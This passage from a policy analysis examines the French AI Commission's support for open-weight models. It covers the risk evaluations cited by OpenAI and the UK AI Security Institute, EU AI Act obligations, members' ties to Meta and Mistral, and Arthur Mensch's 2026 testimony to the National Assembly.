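The protections on those two models depend on keeping the weights private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises the research and commercial benefits of open-weight models but raises the same concerns as Seger and colleagues about recall, safeguards and monitoring.

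OpenAI showed in August 2025 how a developer can test marginal risk before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the company's new open-weight model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI published the weights. The case for release uses the Commission's reasoning and adds the measurement the Commission lacked, but it justifies releasing only that model at that time.

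The evidence on cyber risk has changed the most. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two closed OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

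The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute also tested the models with their safeguards off. This overstates what ordinary customers can do with a closed model, but it would fairly describe what anyone with enough computing power could get from an open model of the same ability.

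The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*, another of its 2026 newsletters, described an open-source model as close behind the American ones. If open models continue to follow at this distance, people will probably be able to download models with comparable hacking skills during 2027. Defenders have until then to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If they have not done so by the time the weights appear, the Commission's claim that open models add no significant cyber risk will be hard to maintain.

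### Evaluation and the law

The Commission supported open models, but it also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it could anticipate new risks, and it asked for investment in countermeasures against cyberattacks and disinformation. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, published by the think tank Institut Montaigne in January 2024, had already called for France to set up an AI evaluation centre that year as the first step towards a full regulatory authority.

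Recommendation 24 proposed €15 million for evaluation, about 0.06 per cent of the Commission's plan. INESIA, the evaluation institute that followed, brings together four existing public bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and the state's digital expertise service. It is not a separate legal entity and has no power of its own to approve or block a model.

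The timing of an evaluation is crucial for open models. Evaluators who find a dangerous ability in a closed model can ask the developer to restrict it the same day. If they find it in a model that people have already downloaded, they can only warn those who may need to defend themselves. The Commission praised openness for making outside evaluation easier, but most outsiders get access only when the developer publishes the weights, which is too late to prevent the release.

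The EU's AI Act goes further because it puts duties on the developer. It has lighter documentation rules for free and open-source models, though their providers still need a copyright policy. The lighter rules don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

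Mistral Large 4 is probably above the threshold. If each of its 4,000 training chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at peak and ran at a third of that speed for the two months, together they performed roughly 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. The Act would still allow Mistral to publish such a model, but Mistral would have to assess and reduce the risks, as the developer of a closed model must. It would have to do most of this work before the release because it cannot recall the weights afterward.

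## The members who favoured openness, and their interests

Three members of the Commission argued publicly for open models while it was preparing its report, and each had ties to a company that released such models. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, and Cédric O advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Critics accused them of writing their companies' strategy into French policy. Their interests are easy to establish, but there is much less evidence that those interests shaped the report.

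### What LeCun and Mensch argued

LeCun made his case in a post on X at the end of October 2023. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, which would come to hold much of human knowledge and culture. If a few companies on the American west coast and in China controlled the assistants, he argued, they would control what everyone reads. He therefore wanted the underlying models to be shared infrastructure, open like much of the software that runs the internet. He also accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying in ways that threatened open research.

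He thought fears of human extinction were misplaced. In the same month he told the Financial Times that the debate was premature until somebody had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. This comparison is relevant to machines that might escape human control, but it hardly addresses the worry about people misusing open weights, because a program does not need to learn as well as a cat to find a flaw in a hospital's network.

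Mensch was more concerned with regulation. In November 2023 he published a statement on the EU's draft AI Act that compared foundation models to programming languages, since people can use either for almost anything. He wanted lawmakers to regulate products, such as diagnostic tools, rather than the underlying models. Companies that had to meet safety rules for their products would then demand reliable models from their suppliers. This could work well for accidents, because a hospital that buys a faulty tool can hold the seller responsible. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model to write malware is not putting a product on the market.

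Some of LeCun's views resemble those in the report. In the Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024), an official English summary, the members wrote that today's systems "will not lead to the end of humanity", contrary to the "horror scenarios put forward by some". But they also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. LeCun had warned that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive, so the report did not simply restate his views.

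### The two open letters

At least four of the fifteen members had already backed openness in writing. LeCun, Mensch, O and Anne Bouverot, the Commission's co-chair, are among the 1,821 signatories of Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, the day before an international AI safety summit opened in Britain. O signed under Mistral's name, although the government had described him as a consultant when it announced the panel six weeks earlier.

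The statement and the Commission's report have several arguments in common:

| Subject | Mozilla | The Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Public access and scrutiny make technology safer | An open ecosystem can help to make AI systems more secure |
| Misuse | People can abuse proprietary technology too | People can also bypass the safeguards of closed models |
| Competition | Openness lowers barriers for new companies, and the wrong regulation concentrates power | Open models make entry easier, and a few companies may dominate the market |
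| Oversight | Openness helps regulators monitor large systems | France needs the capacity to inspect and evaluate models |
| Degrees of openness | A "spectrum" of approaches | A "gradient" |

The Commission added arguments about sovereignty and the French language. Its tone was milder than that of the signatories, who called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm. The Commission did not object to closed models.

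The similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because many people without shares in an AI company held the same views. The statement was signed by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa and several researchers known for criticising large technology companies. Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, and Bruno Sportisse, head of the public research institute Inria, also signed it. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open source AI.

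The second letter, which had narrower support, was published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 3 November 2023. It was addressed to President Biden, and LeCun signed it. The letter objected to Biden's new executive order on AI on the grounds that reporting duties suited to the largest companies would also burden small ones and open source developers. The closest equivalent in the Commission's report is its request for legal certainty for individual contributors.

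Andreessen Horowitz had backed Meta's policy before. In July 2023, Meta published a list of supporters of its "open approach", which included Marc Andreessen and three of his colleagues, a vice-president of Nvidia, and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face (Meta, 2023). Chaumond later signed the Mozilla statement too. In December 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million investment round in Mistral. Some of the most vocal support for openness therefore came from a small group of companies and investors with money at stake, but the Mozilla list shows that support extended well beyond them.

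### What the members stood to gain

Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away while its competitors charged for their models. In February 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that open source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to use improvements made elsewhere. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to agree with LeCun, but his preference for openness predated Llama. He has said that he made open research a condition of joining the company in 2013.

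Mensch's stake was more direct. Mistral published the weights of its first model on 27 September 2023, eight days after the government set up the panel. The release made the small company known to developers around the world.

O was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and became a founding adviser to Mistral the following year. The French press reported in December 2023 that he had paid about €176 for his shares and that they were worth about €23 million after the funding round. When he left government, the authority that oversees the ethics of French public officials restricted his contacts with former ministerial colleagues and departments for three years. O has said publicly that he complied.

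The other members had differing interests. Joëlle Barral worked for Google, which sold access to closed models but also released the weights of a smaller family, Gemma, in February 2024. Gaël Varoquaux came from public research and helped to create scikit-learn, a free software library that data scientists use worldwide. His reasons for valuing openness did not depend on Mistral, but he knew its founder well, having been one of Mensch's doctoral supervisors. Martin Tisné worked in philanthropy, and his later role at Current AI shows that members from outside industry could also benefit from the Commission's ideas.

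Critics who look only at the report's recommendation on openness, which had no budget, may miss the parts that were worth far more to Mistral. The Commission also proposed a €10 billion investment fund for AI, a tax credit for companies that train models on computers in France, and a European order to secure chips for French developers. Any French AI company could hope to gain from these measures, but few were as well placed to do so as Mistral.

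### France's position in the AI Act talks

The Commission was working while EU institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act. In June 2023, O had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the draft would harm European competitiveness. That autumn he said the Act could kill Mistral. The dispute was about whether the law should impose duties on companies that develop foundation models as well as on those who use the models in products.

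On this point the French government's position was close to Mistral's. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. In December negotiators agreed to impose binding duties on developers instead. President Macron criticised the agreement two days later, and France withheld its approval until February 2024.

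Mistral lobbied with help from O, a former minister, but this does not prove that he or Mensch determined the French position. Germany had its own model developer, Aleph Alpha, and Italy supported the same proposal. A French government that wanted a national competitor to OpenAI would have had reason to listen to Mistral without any pressure from O. As a minister in 2020, O joined his Dutch counterpart in calling for a European authority to regulate the largest technology companies. His later position may reflect his shares in Mistral, but someone who wanted strict rules for dominant platforms could also sincerely want lighter ones for new companies.

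The Commission had no formal role in the negotiations. In its report, which came after the agreement, it demanded that the authorities enforce the Act's transparency rules on training data so that developers respect copyright. A model developer would not have been expected to volunteer this demand, though the Commission wanted enforcement done in "the simplest possible way" for both developers and rights holders.

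### Mistral's agreement with Microsoft

On 26 February 2024, sixteen days before the Commission delivered its report, Mistral launched Mistral Large, a closed model, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Customers could use the model through Mistral's own service or Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also agreed to invest €15 million, much less than Mistral had raised in its December funding round.

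The announcement embarrassed people who had defended Mistral as an independent, open alternative to American companies. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, said the talk of European champions had been a front for large American technology companies. Mensch replied on X that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models and asked for patience, since it had only 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips. He described Mistral as an independent European company.

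Van Sparrentak's accusation went further than the facts supported, because a company can lobby for itself and later sign a distribution agreement with a larger one. But the launch showed that Mistral wanted to be free to publish some models and sell access to others, without special duties for either. The Commission's view that open and closed systems would coexist suited this business well, though it also accurately described the market in 2024.

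### The conflict-of-interest charge

The campaign group Pause IA objected at length in its counter-report that people with a stake in the AI industry had helped write the state's policy towards that industry. The charge contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Some members clearly had conflicting interests. The government appointed them in a personal capacity, so LeCun did not speak for Meta or Mensch for Mistral, but this did not remove any financial interest they had through a salary or shareholding. The Artificial Intelligence Commission stated that it had worked independently of "the executive and legislative powers", but made no similar statement about companies. Its list of members omits their employers.

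It is much harder to establish whether these interests influenced the report. LeCun, Mensch and O were only three of the fifteen members, too few to form a majority, but a few specialists can persuade the rest of a panel on technical questions. The shared arguments and the timing of the Mozilla statement are equally compatible with such influence and with a panel that agreed from the start, since Bouverot and the digital minister had also signed the statement. Historians would need drafts of section 1.9, minutes of the discussions, or accounts from members who disagreed to settle the question.

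Parts of the report also went against the interests of the companies concerned. The Commission wanted to enforce transparency about training data, strengthen European competition policy, and extend the Digital Markets Act, which already applied to Meta. A panel controlled by its industry members would probably have left these proposals out, or at least made them vaguer.

Neither of these claims shows that the report was wrong about openness. LeCun could have been right about open models even though he worked for a company that profited from them. The Commission's misreading of the RAND study helped the case for openness, but its misuse of the 70 per cent figure for disinformation made openness look worse. These mistakes suggest hurried work more than a consistent attempt to protect a product.

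Defenders of the panel can also point out that in 2023 few people in France had trained a large language model, and most of them worked for companies. A commission without such people might have misunderstood the technology. But the Commission could have questioned Mensch and LeCun as witnesses, asked them to withdraw while the others agreed the text on openness, or printed each member's interests beside their name. Any of these steps would have kept the expertise and made the conclusion more credible.

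### LeCun and Meta part ways

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta. He founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that develops "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves and use this to predict the results of actions. He has continued to argue for open models since leaving Meta, which makes it less likely that he was merely repeating his employer's policy.

Meta became more cautious about opening its models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open future versions. Meta's commercial decisions determined whether French start-ups could get the weights, as they could for Llama but not for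 its successor.

### What Mistral told the National Assembly

Mensch returned to the subject under oath on 12 May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that he and his co-founders had seen an oligopoly forming when they worked for large American companies, and had published their first model so that anyone could modify it and run it anywhere. He called this a technique for decentralising the industry and displacing established players. In 2024 the Commission had described easier market entry as a public benefit of openness. Mensch presented it as Mistral's strategy, which is consistent with the Commission's view.

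By then Mistral had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. It was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026. Mensch described how a company that gives models away can still make money. It runs models for customers and charges by the amount of text, for example €1 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and €3 per million that the model produces. It also installs its software on customers' machines for a licence fee and builds applications for large companies.

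Openness took up little of the hearing. Mensch spent far more time on sovereignty. He defined it much as the Commission had, as leverage over foreign suppliers rather than isolation. He estimated that if European organisations spent a tenth of their wage bill on AI and bought all of it abroad, the trade deficit would grow by about €1 trillion. He also warned that a foreign government or supplier could cut off access, which would be especially serious for the army.

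As a remedy, he wanted governments to concentrate public orders on European AI and the research behind it, which would benefit Mistral. Public bodies already accounted for about 20 per cent of the company's software revenue, and French ones for 10 per cent. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, supported a European preference in public procurement and a definition of "sovereign cloud" that excludes foreign-controlled companies. These are ordinary requests from a supplier, and a French deputy could support them on national security grounds, but neither depends on Mistral publishing any weights.

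Mensch's views on regulation had changed little since 2023. He complained that European rules on data, copyright and AI overlap, and argued that regulation favours large companies because they can absorb the cost. Mistral had a compliance team of five, which he called manageable for a company of its size but frightening for somebody starting out. By his reasoning, the rules he opposed could now give Mistral an advantage over smaller European rivals, though its American competitors were much bigger.

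The deputies also asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its ability to find security flaws. Mensch accused an American competitor of "marketing of fear" and said that such abilities had been rising steadily across the industry for six months. He said Mistral's own models could find every vulnerability that Mythos was credited with finding. He concluded that France must control the technology itself, because it could not let a foreign model scan its army's code. If he was right about Mistral's models, however, publishing their weights would give the same ability to anyone with the computers to run them. Neither he nor the deputies discussed whether Mistral should publish them.

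Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, ended by asking whether Americans could buy Mistral. Mensch answered that American venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of the company, that it refused takeover offers, and that it intended to list its shares eventually. He said he would have preferred European investors, but there had been none.
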